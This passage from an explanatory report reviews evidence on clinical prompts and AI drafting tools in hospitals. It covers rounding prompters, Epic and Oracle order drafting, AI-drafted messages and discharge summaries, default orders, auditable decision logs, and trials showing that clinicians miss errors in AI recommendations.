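A 2026 study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, is much less convincing. Alerts prompted staff to review a patient's treatment, but the review was optional. Of the 2,906 patients with an alert, those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours had about half as many cardiac arrests as the rest. But the staff's response determined which group a patient was in, so a patient who had an arrest before anyone reached the bedside could have been counted in the comparison group.

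### A person who speaks up on rounds

Researchers have also tested prompts without AI by having a person raise overlooked items during intensive care rounds, the daily discussions in which a team reviews its patients one by one. These studies are the best evidence on whether a well-timed question changes care, regardless of who or what asks it.

In 2009, the medical intensive care unit at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago had two teams that admitted patients on alternate days. Both had the same daily checklist. On one team, a resident physician with no role in the patients' care joined the rounds as a prompter and spoke only if the team skipped one of six topics: weaning from the ventilator, antibiotics without a confirmed infection, central venous catheters, urinary catheters, and preventive treatment for blood clots and for stress ulcers. If nobody mentioned a patient's central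 catheter, the prompter stated how many days it had been in and asked, "Do you want to continue it?"

Weiss, Moazed and colleagues (2011), in *Prompting Physicians to Address a Daily Checklist and Process of Care*, compared 140 patients whose team was prompted to address the checklist with 125 patients whose team had the checklist but no prompting. The prompters found something to raise on 65% of patient-days, most often a urinary catheter or an antibiotic. With prompting, the median time on antibiotics without a confirmed infection was two days instead of three, and central catheters stayed in for three days instead of five. Of the prompted team's patients, 10.0% died in hospital, compared with 20.8% of the other team's. After adjustment for severity of illness, the odds ratio for death was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.76). The checklist alone seemed to have no effect on mortality,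 since the unprompted team's rate was about the same as the unit's in the previous year.

It is hard to believe that a few questions halved mortality, and the researchers had not expected it. The comparison rests on 14 deaths against 26, and they accept that chance may explain part of the difference. It also involved only two teams of doctors, who may have differed in other ways. Patients on the prompted team received preventive treatment for clots on an average of 96% of eligible days, compared with 76% on the other team, but the prompters had to mention it on only 1.5% of days. Either having a prompter present made the team more careful in general, or that team was already better at giving this treatment.

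The same group then tried to explain the difference in mortality. In *Empiric antibiotic, mechanical ventilation, and central venous catheter duration*, Weiss, Persell and colleagues (2012) calculated that shorter antibiotic courses accounted for 15.2% of the benefit among patients who received empiric antibiotics. Most of the mortality difference remained unexplained. In *A Clinical Trial Comparing Physician Prompting With an Unprompted Automated Electronic Checklist*, Weiss, Dibardino and colleagues (2013) tested prompts about antibiotics only, in a second experiment with 296 patients. Doctors who heard a spoken prompt stopped or narrowed antibiotics more than four times as often as doctors who had only an electronic checklist. As in the first study, face-to-face prompting changed what doctors did, but this time hospital mortality did not differ significantly.

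Cavalcanti, Bozza, Machado and colleagues later ran a far larger trial in Brazil, reported in *Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention With Daily Round Checklists* (2016). They randomised 118 intensive care units, half to a prompting program and half to usual care, and enrolled 6,761 patients. The trial protocol, Cavalcanti's *A cluster randomized trial of a multifaceted quality improvement intervention* (2015), describes the routine. A nurse read a checklist aloud on rounds, the team answered, and the doctors wrote down the day's goals. Between 3 and 5 p.m., a nurse went through the goals and asked the on-call physician to deal with any still open. The organisers also visited every unit, texted reminders to staff and gave the units monthly feedback.

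Mortality was 32.9% in the units with the program and 34.8% in the others. The difference disappeared after adjustment for how ill the patients were and for each unit's earlier mortality, with an odds ratio of 1.02 (interval 0.82 to 1.26). Six of 20 secondary outcomes improved, including the use of central and urinary catheters, the avoidance of heavy sedation and the staff's view of teamwork. According to Pillar's *Brazil QI Intervention Did Not Reduce Mortality* (2016), only the result for urinary catheters remained significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

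The confidence intervals for mortality in the 2011 Chicago study and the Brazilian trial don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the different results. The difference could come from bias in the Chicago comparison or from a real difference between the interventions. The Chicago prompter had no other job, spoke to the senior doctors as they were making decisions, and raised only topics they had not already covered. The Brazilian nurse read out every item for every patient, and the afternoon reminder went to the doctor on call. Cavalcanti told Pillar that the program had only a modest effect on care, that many checklist items have an uncertain effect on survival, and that six months may have been too short. The trial did not analyse changes in antibiotic use or daily breathing trials, but it found no change in ventilator-free days.

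The Brazilian trial deserves far more weight as evidence on deaths, because it randomised many units and not just two teams. A later meta-analysis, *Impact of rounding checklists on patient outcomes* (MacKinnon et al., 2024), found 20% lower in-hospital mortality with rounding checklists. But that figure comes from 12 observational studies and no randomised trials, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

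### The Pittsburgh voice assistant

A hospital can't assign an extra doctor to every round to notice what the team doesn't mention. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh have tried to automate that job. Their software records and transcribes the team's discussion, then uses a set of rules to identify which recommended practices apply to the patient and which of those nobody has addressed. It would then prompt the team only about the unaddressed practices.

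*A voice-based digital assistant for intelligent prompting of evidence-based practices* (King, Angus and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the software on recordings of 106 rounding discussions. Experienced critical care nurses had observed the same rounds and noted which prompts they would have given, and the researchers treated the nurses' judgement as correct. That choice has some support from a related study, reported in AACN's *Checklist Prompters Support ICU Rounds*, in which a single trained observer could reliably tell which items a team had covered.

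The software's positive predictive value was 45% and its sensitivity 68%. It would have produced 56% fewer prompts than a paper checklist that raises every item every time. These figures imply that, of 100 items on the paper checklist, about 29 needed raising. The software would raise 44, of which 20 would be useful and 24 unnecessary, compared with about 71 unnecessary prompts on paper. It would also fail to raise nine items that the team had missed. These may matter more than the unnecessary prompts, because a team used to the software could take the absence of a prompt to mean that everything has been covered. A paper checklist avoids this risk by raising every item.

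The software analysed the recordings afterwards and never interrupted a round, so it is unknown whether doctors would respond to it as they did to the resident in Chicago. Weiss and colleagues warned in 2011 that an electronic prompt might not reproduce the benefit of a face-to-face one. The University of Pittsburgh's undated page *Ambient Monitoring and Interaction with a Team* lists a prototype and pilot studies as next steps. The publication list in lead developer King's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) included no trial on live rounds as of December 2025. Today's language models would probably follow a conversation better than the 2023 software did, but that alone wouldn't show whether a team welcomes the interruption.

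### Prompts about prognosis and comfort care

Guidelines recommend that intensive care doctors discuss the likely outcome with seriously ill patients and their families, and mention the option of care focused only on comfort. According to PAIR Center's *Prognosticating Outcomes and Nudging Decisions with Electronic Records in the ICU*, these discussions often happen late or not at all.

Courtright, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients*, tested whether prompts in the electronic health record could lead to earlier conversations about serious illness. The trial covered 3,500 hospital stays in 17 intensive care units at 10 hospitals between 2018 and 2020. All the patients had a chronic serious illness and had been on a ventilator for at least 48 hours. Doctors supplied the prognosis, so the trial did not test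 an AI prediction. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit begins with usual care and the units switch to the prompts at different times. The trial compared usual care, each of two prompts alone, and both prompts together. Clinicians completed the requested document for 75% of patients.

In the prognosis arm, clinicians had to record the condition they expected the patient to be in after six months, including how well the patient would function. The researchers report no benefit from this prompt alone. It seems that doctors can record a poor prognosis without changing how they treat the patient.

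Clinicians in the treatment-alternative arm were prompted to say whether they had offered comfort-focused care and, if not, why not. In this arm, 10.9% of patients were discharged to hospice care, compared with 7.3% under usual care, an adjusted difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 10). Orders for comfort care also came earlier, after 3.6 days instead of 4.5.

With both prompts, 8.9% of patients went to hospice. The adjusted difference was again 6 points, but the interval ran from 0 to 12, and comfort-care orders did not come significantly earlier. Adding the prognosis question to the comfort-care question had no apparent benefit.

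The main outcome was length of stay in hospital, and none of the prompts changed it. The researchers counted a death as an extremely long stay, so that earlier deaths could not make a prompt look successful. Mortality didn't change either. The trial had 22 secondary outcomes and three comparisons with usual care, so one or two positive findings could easily be luck. The pattern is still plausible, because a clinician who has to explain why they did not offer something has a reason to offer it. Whether more hospice care is good depends on what the patients wanted, and the trial's outcomes did not include whether treatment matched their wishes.

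A weaker kind of prompt had no measurable effect in Australia. *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* describes a trial with 14 clinical teams at three hospitals, where staff screened patients aged 75 and over and told the treating team which of them might be near the end of life. There were 4,268 such patients, with a median age of 84. The share who went to intensive care did not fall. According to *Process evaluation of a tailored nudge intervention to promote appropriate care*, the teams received a flag or alert in real time, then an email at the end of each screening day. Many of the doctors had presumably already noticed the risk, given the patients' age.

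*Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention* cites an earlier trial in cancer clinics, where prompts based on a risk model quadrupled the rate of advance care planning. An oncologist who sees patients by appointment has more control over when to discuss it than a ward team does, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same increase on its wards.

### Who does what after the prompt

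A discussion prompt makes more staff aware of a risk. Before Stanford's alert, perhaps one nurse was worried about a patient. Afterwards the nurse, the charge nurse and the junior doctors all know. Sharing this knowledge helps on a ward where people go off shift. The alert also gives a nurse a reason to call a doctor who might dismiss a personal hunch. The record may show who received the alert, which could matter if someone later sues.

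But when four people know about a risk, each can assume that another is dealing with it. In Stanford's survey of 19 resident physicians, half said they responded to alerts by contacting or visiting the nurse, and half said they took no personal action. Stanford reports that 64% said the nurse also contacted them after an alert, and 30% of physicians said they had recently assessed the patient, so doing more seemed redundant. Nurses contributed to every completed huddle, whereas physicians documented very little. In practice, nurses became responsible for making sure the conversation happened. Treatment usually needs a doctor's order, so the person pushing for action often could not take it.

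A huddle can also end without anyone responsible for the next step. "Continue to monitor" is a sensible decision for many of the four in five patients whose alert is false, but someone still has to check the patient again, and Stanford's published list of responses doesn't specify who or when. The limit on phone alerts makes this more important. If a team decides at 10 a.m. to keep monitoring a patient who gets worse at 4 p.m., the phones won't alert anyone again that day.

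The Brazilian program dealt with this by having a nurse follow up on unfinished goals every afternoon, and Kaiser's remote nurses check that hospital staff have completed the agreed steps. Brazil's results show that good follow-up cannot make a checklist effective if its items have little effect on survival. Follow-up may still be worthwhile when the next step clearly matters, such as a second look at a patient who is struggling to breathe.

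Prompts can also influence a discussion by leaving things out. The Chicago prompters covered six topics from a longer checklist, and a team short of time may come to treat the prompted topics as the ones that matter. Software that prepares the material for a meeting could have the same effect. Syfrah reproduces a registry entry for a study of an AI assistant that writes an overview of the patient's time in intensive care before rounds and retrieves passages from a hand-picked set of protocols. A team that works from such an overview may never discuss a problem that is missing from it, because an omission, unlike a wrong drug order, doesn't appear on the screen for anyone to object to.

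Information can influence a team's decision even when it comes without advice. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) designed several displays for doctors treating sepsis in intensive care. One showed how often clinicians had given fluids or drugs that raise blood pressure in similar cases, but not how those patients fared. The researchers point out that doctors could take the most common action as a recommendation, although the display made none. A prompt that quotes common practice can therefore push staff towards it, which is a particular concern if that practice is poor.

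### What to put in a prompt

A useful prompt explains why it has appeared, gives the evidence, asks a question, names the person who has to respond and sets a deadline. For an invented patient on a medical ward, it might read:

> Mr Ortiz has about a one in five chance of needing intensive care or a rapid response team in the next 6 to 18 hours. Since 6 a.m., his breathing rate has gone from 18 to 28 and his need for oxygen has doubled. Does he need new tests, different treatment or a move to a higher level of care? Nurse Lee is to call Dr Shah by 11 a.m., and Dr Shah is to record the decision and the time of the next check.

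Staff can use the reason and the evidence to check the alert against what they see. If the oxygen reading came from a loose sensor, Nurse Lee can find that out in seconds. Stanford's alert gave the level of risk without the measurements behind it, but staff could check the record to see how much each measurement had contributed to the score.

The team should be able to answer the question with a decision. Asking whether to keep a catheter is better than announcing that the patient has one, because the doctor has to say yes or no. When staff tend to avoid a subject, Courtright's trial suggests also asking them for a reason if they decide not to raise it. That could be counterproductive if prompts are frequent, since busy people soon learn to type any reason that dismisses the prompt.

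To name the right person, the software needs an accurate rota, or it will assign the task to someone who has gone home. It also needs a deputy for when Dr Shah is busy with a resuscitation. Stanford's procedure set a two-hour deadline for the huddle, but staff saw only a request in the alert to connect "as soon as possible", which is easy to postpone.

None of the trials tested these elements separately, so the case for them rests on the successes and failures of whole programs. Including one element also leaves less room for the others. A prompt that takes a minute to read is reasonable for one or two patients a day but unworkable for thirty, so a hospital that wants its staff to have these conversations has to be strict about which patients trigger a prompt.

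## Drafts and orders that wait for a signature

A doctor who decides on antibiotics after a prompt such as a sepsis alert still has to choose the drug, look up the dose and enter the order, and she may notice along the way that something doesn't fit. When the software drafts the order, it has already done those steps. She can approve the draft with a click, but to correct it she has to read it, compare it with the chart and retype part of it. If she is too busy to think about the draft, she may well sign it, whereas nothing happens if she is too busy to think about a prompt.

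### From a conversation to a prepared order

In February 2026, Epic and its competitor Oracle both released software that turns a conversation into orders. Epic says its AI Charting tool listens during a visit, drafts the clinician's note and queues up orders. TechTarget reported that seven organizations had the tool at release. By August, clinicians in more than 70 specialties were using Epic's charting software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

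The version from Oracle (2026) drafts orders for laboratory tests, scans, new and repeat prescriptions, and follow-up appointments. People rarely speak a complete order, so the software fills the gaps from the patient's earlier orders, the doctor's saved favourites and the organization's preferences.

Suppose a doctor tells a patient with an irregular heartbeat, "Let's put you back on apixaban," a drug that prevents clots, but doesn't mention a dose. Two years ago the patient took 5 mg twice a day. Since then she has turned 80 and her weight has fallen to 58 kg, and the recommended dose at that age and weight is half as much.

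| Step | What the software might do | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | Record the visit | State the dose aloud |
| Finding orders | Treat "back on apixaban" as an order | See it in the queue, and delete it if it was only an idea |
| Filling in details | Copy 5 mg twice a day from the old prescription | See the dose and change it |
| Waiting | Hold the order in the queue | Sign it, edit it, delete it or leave it |

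Nearly all of the doctor's control comes at the end, when she reviews the draft and signs it. Neither company says in its announcement whether the screen distinguishes a dose the doctor spoke from one the software supplied. This matters because she can check her own words from memory but has to look up anything the software added. She is even less likely to notice when the software misses an order.

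Both companies describe these orders as coming out of visits or appointments, which suggests they are used more in clinics than on wards. For inpatients, draft notes are better documented than draft orders. Oracle (2026) extended its note drafting to emergency departments and wards in March. The software combines the current conversation with earlier days' notes, overnight events, scan results and medication changes, and a clinician then edits and signs the draft. One hazard is that the software can draw on an error in Monday's signed note when it drafts Tuesday's.

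Epic describes an AI-drafted shift summary that nurses review and edit before signing, and reports that nurses write notes 85% faster this way. If that means 85% less time, a ten-minute note would take a minute and a half, including any time spent checking it.

### The pharmacy agent at Advocate Health

After a doctor signs a drug order in a hospital, a pharmacist normally verifies it. Advocate Health, a large American health system, now uses an AI agent at this step. It built the agent with Agent Factory, Epic's platform for building, running and monitoring agents.

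MedCity News (2026) describes Agent Factory as a drag-and-drop tool that hospital staff can use without writing code. Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26* (2026) reports that they can also give an agent their local policies and decide when to deploy it. Early adopters have the tool now, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027. Phil Lindemann, an Epic vice president, told MedCity News that customers build within Epic's "existing guardrails and controls" and that some tools go from concept to use in days or weeks. That is very little time to test something a ward will rely on. Adam Farren, who runs a rival records company, Canvas Medical, doubts that hospitals are ready for the platform and advises them to begin with agents that do one narrow job. Farren has a commercial interest, but his advice is sensible.

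Advocate's pharmacy agent has a narrower job than Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) suggests with the phrase "autonomous agents handling inpatient pharmacy". According to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026), the agent reads the patient's history, medications, clinical activity and progress notes, then writes a short summary to help the pharmacist, who still verifies the order. In UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *Pharmacy’s AI-Powered Future* (2026), an Epic executive describes AI for pharmacists in similarly modest terms, as summaries tailored to a specialty and a way to search the chart by asking questions.

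"Autonomous" here seems to mean that the agent gathers and summarises information on its own. A hospital still has to check which records the software can read, where it can write, and whether its output can change an order or reach a patient before a person approves it. As HLTH describes it, the pharmacy agent reads a lot of information but doesn't change the patient's treatment. In the same article, HLTH also uses "autonomous" for Advocate's infusion clinic agents, which automate parts of scheduling and of communication with patients through MyChart, Epic's patient portal. A wrong message about how to prepare for an infusion could affect a patient directly, and HLTH doesn't say whether staff approve each message.

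Software with few permissions can still have a lot of influence. If the pharmacist checks the apixaban order against a summary that omits the patient's weight, both the doctor and the pharmacist can miss a wrong dose. A second check is most useful when it can fail independently of the first, but here both people may be relying on software that reads the same chart. Shorter summaries also have to leave more out, and ECU Health shortened the similar summaries it uses in discharge planning after staff complained.

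### Errors in drafted messages

In a 2025 simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues measured how many errors doctors catch in AI drafts. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of these, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

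epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that the errors were either factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions, and that 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts went out entirely unedited. If that range covers the four drafts, then at most nine of the 20 doctors sent any one of them untouched. But at least 13 doctors failed to fix each error. At least four doctors per draft must therefore have changed something and still left the error in. An edit is weak evidence that someone checked the facts, since a doctor can soften the greeting and overlook the dose.

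The study was small, and no patient was at risk. It also had no comparison group of doctors writing their own replies, who would have made some mistakes too. More than one in five drafts had an error, and if errors are rarer in practice, doctors may be less watchful than they were in the simulation.

Clinicians have not used most of the replies that AI drafts to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that staff in other live pilots also used few drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save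 time.

Those pilots used older models, but the complaint has persisted. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors and tested drafts by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and could add to the editing work.

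Approving a draft is the easiest option only when the draft looks right. If it is obviously wrong, a doctor can discard it and write two lines of her own. A draft that reads well but contains one error is more dangerous. Better models should make fewer errors, but more of their drafts will look right, so staff will have less reason to read them closely.

Washington University in St. Louis, which uses Epic's drafts, tells patients that the AI never sends a message by itself and that a member of the care team always reviews, edits or discards the draft. That describes what the software is permitted to do, but the doctors in the simulation had the same control.

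Staff at Summit Health accept 92% of AI-written responses for medication prior authorizations (requests for an insurer's approval) without edits, Fierce Healthcare reports. Such a high rate may mean that the drafts are excellent or that staff have stopped reading them. A hospital could find out by planting errors in a test system, as Biro and colleagues did.

### Drafted discharge summaries

A discharge summary tells the patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what needs to happen next. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 draft the main sections from the notes of patients at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. They developed the model's instructions on 43 cases and tested the final version on nine others. Junior doctors reviewed each draft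 and said whether they would sign it.

The reviewers would have signed eight of the nine, five of them only after minor changes. Nine cases are too few to establish much, since the 95% confidence interval for the share they would refuse is 2% to 43%. They judged the clinical summary inaccurate in two cases and the follow-up plan in two.

In three of the nine cases, the reviewers had to ask the treating team for information missing from the notes. Carenzo and colleagues point out that doctors rarely record completing a task, so the model has to infer what is still outstanding. Phone advice from specialists often never reaches the notes. A doctor who carefully compares the draft with the chart will miss these gaps, because the chart has them too. A doctor who looked after the patient is more likely to notice them before signing.

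Each evaluation took about ten minutes, including the time to fill in a form. At that rate, a doctor with six patients going home would spend an hour checking. According to Epic, as reported by Fierce Healthcare, clinicians at several organizations finish discharge summaries 20% to 30% faster with its drafts. If doctors are really reading what they sign, this modest saving is more credible than a huge one would be.

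Imperial College London also describes a much larger comparison, covering 1,294 hospital stays. GPT-4o-mini drafted the summaries for half, and the other half kept the clinician's original. Twelve doctors who did not know which summaries were AI-drafted approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. They also judged the AI summaries less likely to contain potentially harmful errors or omissions, though some AI summaries included incorrect information.

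By contrast, in the Dutch study *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians, also unaware of the source, assessed 292 pairs of summaries. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%, and they rejected 3.1% of the AI versions. The AI summaries were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete.

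The two studies addressed different questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the human summaries seem to have been much weaker in London than in the Netherlands, which would make the drafts there look better by comparison. A hospital considering such a tool would learn most by comparing its drafts with summaries by the hospital's own doctors. It would also have to monitor how doctors use the tool on the wards, because the reviewers in these studies had been asked to look for faults, while a doctor at the end of a shift is mainly trying to get the patient home.

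### Orders that go ahead unless someone cancels them

A prepared order takes effect only after somebody approves it, while a default order, like the automatic lactate test for possible sepsis, goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. A doctor who opens a default order, considers it and lets it stand has made the decision. If nobody opens it, the order still goes ahead with no human in the loop, even if hospital policy describes the arrangement differently.

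The best measure of how strongly a default changes hospital care comes from a trial without AI. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) studied patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure at 11 US hospitals. Palliative care specialists treat symptoms and help patients decide what they want from treatment. Under usual care, a doctor had to order the consultation. Under the default, the electronic record ordered it automatically, and doctors could cancel it, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, like Courtright's later trial of prompts.

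The main analysis covered 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours. With the default order, 43.9% had a consultation, compared with 16.6% under usual care, and consultations came after an average of 3.4 days instead of 4.6. Doctors had the same choice in both arms, and the default order changed only what happened when they did nothing.

Although a default order is a strong push, more than half of the patients who had one still had no consultation. Some doctors will have cancelled the order, and the trial did not require hospitals to add palliative care staff, so some teams may have been unable to see everyone.

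Length of stay, the main outcome, did not change, and there was no clear difference in in-hospital deaths. More patients left the hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order (odds ratio 1.40, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.63), and more went to hospice care (odds ratio 1.30, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.57).

In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm in the electronic record selected 562 outpatients with advanced cancer in a community oncology network. Patients in the intervention group received a default order for palliative care, and clinicians who opted out were asked to give a reason. Consultations rose from 8% to 44%, and the share of patients who received cancer drugs such as chemotherapy near the end of life fell from 16% to 6%. The request for a reason may account for part of the change, so the trial doesn't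 isolate the effect of the default order.

A default would also make a wrong order more likely to go through. An unnecessary palliative care consultation does little harm because it is a conversation. Doctors would probably check a drug more carefully if the software had ordered it by default, but neither trial tested that.

### What a signature should leave on record

A signature alone on the apixaban order would show only that the doctor clicked. To find out whether she made a decision, a reviewer would need to know what evidence she was shown, which options she had and what she changed. The record might show that the 5 mg dose came from a two-year-old prescription, that the screen displayed the patient's current weight, that 2.5 mg was available, and that the doctor signed without an edit. For a default order, the record would also have to show whether anyone opened the order before it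 took effect, because an order that a doctor read and accepted would otherwise look the same as one that nobody read.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, built an agent called Decision2Care that keeps the software's half of such a record. At each step, a model receives a question with a fixed set of answers and gives each answer a probability. A separate program then applies fixed rules, such as ordering a test if its probability reaches 0.5. The log holds the question, the patient data used, every probability and the rule. A reviewer can ask the model the same question again, or delete a test result and see whether the answer changes. Unlike most agents based on language models, which write out their reasoning and may leave out the finding that drove the decision, Decision2Care generates no text for its decisions.

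For one patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the log shows how the agent reached its antibiotic order. The agent first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone, but its allergy check flagged ceftriaxone, which is related to cefaclor. The check then also flagged cefazolin. The third choice, metronidazole with ciprofloxacin, passed. A doctor who wonders why the final order isn't the usual combination can read the log and decide whether the allergy justifies the change.

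Bao and colleagues tested the agent on past records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly, in a median of 2.2 seconds. Agents based on language models scored between 86.1% and 91.7% but took more than 90 seconds. When the researchers set a confidence threshold to decide which cases should go to a clinician, the agent kept 269 cases and got 265 right.

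Each of the four confident errors resulted from a single imaging report. One patient had pancreatitis, but the ultrasound report called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), and the agent adopted that diagnosis without ever ordering the blood test for pancreatic enzymes. In the other three cases, the agent reached the correct diagnosis when the researchers removed the report.

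The researchers could find these errors because they knew the recorded diagnoses. On a ward, nobody would know which four of the 269 cases to check. The model also answers an average of 233 questions per case, and no doctor will read that many entries before signing. A log like this can help work out later what went wrong. To prevent the error, the hospital would need to show the few entries that matter next to the signature, such as the report that changed the diagnosis and the obvious test that nobody ordered.

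Reviewers may be lenient even when they take their time. Bao and colleagues asked three intensive care doctors to review the agent's predictions of death in 72 cases, which the researchers had chosen so that many predictions would be wrong. The predictions of death within 90 days were wrong in 33 of the 72 cases. The doctors still rated the prediction as at least defensible in 84% of their reviews. But a defensible prediction can turn out wrong, and in 20 of the 33 cases at least two of the doctors had made the same mistake.

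The whole evaluation was retrospective, so no clinician used the log to decide on a patient's treatment. Bao and colleagues expect that clinicians could use it to approve, modify or reject an order, and they call for prospective studies of whether it changes decisions. The log covers the agent's questions, data and rules, but a hospital would also have to record what the clinician opened, how long the order was on her screen, and the wording before and after her edits. Staff may resent being timed, and a long pause could just mean that the clinician was interrupted. But if most signatures on a ward come within two seconds of the order appearing, the hospital knows that hardly anyone there is reviewing the drafts.

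## Whether clinicians catch a wrong recommendation

Clinician review protects patients only if the clinician notices when the software is wrong. The doctors who missed two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages could have corrected them. Researchers usually attribute such misses to automation bias, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides into two kinds of error. An error of commission means following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, such as signing for 5 mg of apixaban when the chart shows that the patient is 80 and weighs 58 kg. An error of omission means failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

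*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses the term "cognitive deference" for giving an AI recommendation more weight than one's own assessment. Whether this is appropriate depends on how good the recommendation is and on the clinician's reasons for accepting it. A junior doctor who defers to a tool that is usually right will usually be right too, but she can't tell in advance which recommendations will be wrong.

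### Time pressure, fluent text and rare errors

Some recommendations take much longer to check than others. A doctor can compare a dose with a patient's weight in seconds, but to check a proposed diagnosis she may have to work through the whole case herself. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to software more as its output gets harder to verify, and junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, adds three more factors: fatigue late in a shift, financial incentives to work fast, and the feeling that responsibility lies partly with someone or something else.

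A language model can state a wrong dose as confidently as a right one, so clinicians also lose the warning that an unsure colleague's hesitation usually gives. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Much of their evidence comes from outside hospitals, especially programmers who supervise AI agents. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent text worsens automation bias but found no study that had tested this directly.

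Checking feels pointless when errors are rare. If one draft in 100 contains a serious error and each check takes two minutes, a doctor who catches every error still spends 200 minutes for each one she finds. Few people stay attentive through that many uneventful checks. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop reviewing them closely. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, compares doctors in this new role to airline pilots after autopilots spread in the 1970s and 1980s. Pilots began to miss warnings, trust the system too much and lose manual skill, and the industry had to redesign its systems and training.

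More reliable software can be safer even if its reviewers become less careful. Suppose that 10 drafts in 100 are wrong and staff catch 60% of them, so four errors get through. If a better model makes two errors in 100 drafts and its less careful reviewers catch 20% of them, an average of 1.6 get through. The hospital is better off, but it is relying on the model and should not count the reviewers as much of a safeguard.

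People also follow wrong advice when errors are common. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No patient's care depended on the answers, which may have made the radiologists less careful than usual.

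Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study that measured errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But it suggests that staff can be reassured by the absence of an alert, which no approval screen would reveal.

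### A trial with AI-trained physicians

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan to test whether doctors who know about these risks can avoid them. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. The results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

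Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and could also read a recommendation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers left all six recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they planted errors in three of the six. The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and the researchers thought a trained doctor should be able to spot them. Three physicians scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps in each answer, without knowing which group it came from.

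The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the model.

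The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, but only three had errors. If the errors affected only those three, the average loss on them was about 28 points. The comparison group received good advice rather than working without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two.

The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of AI training were still vulnerable to errors they had been taught to look for, at least on written cases and with an error rate far higher than a hospital would tolerate. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because everyone had received it. As Sánchez points out, untrained doctors might have done even worse.

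### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation?

The doctors' lower scores may have little to do with automation. Doctors also make worse decisions when they get a wrong laboratory result or bad advice from a specialist, so the trial may have shown only the ordinary effect of false information. Qazi and colleagues can't rule this out, because all the planted errors came from the AI.

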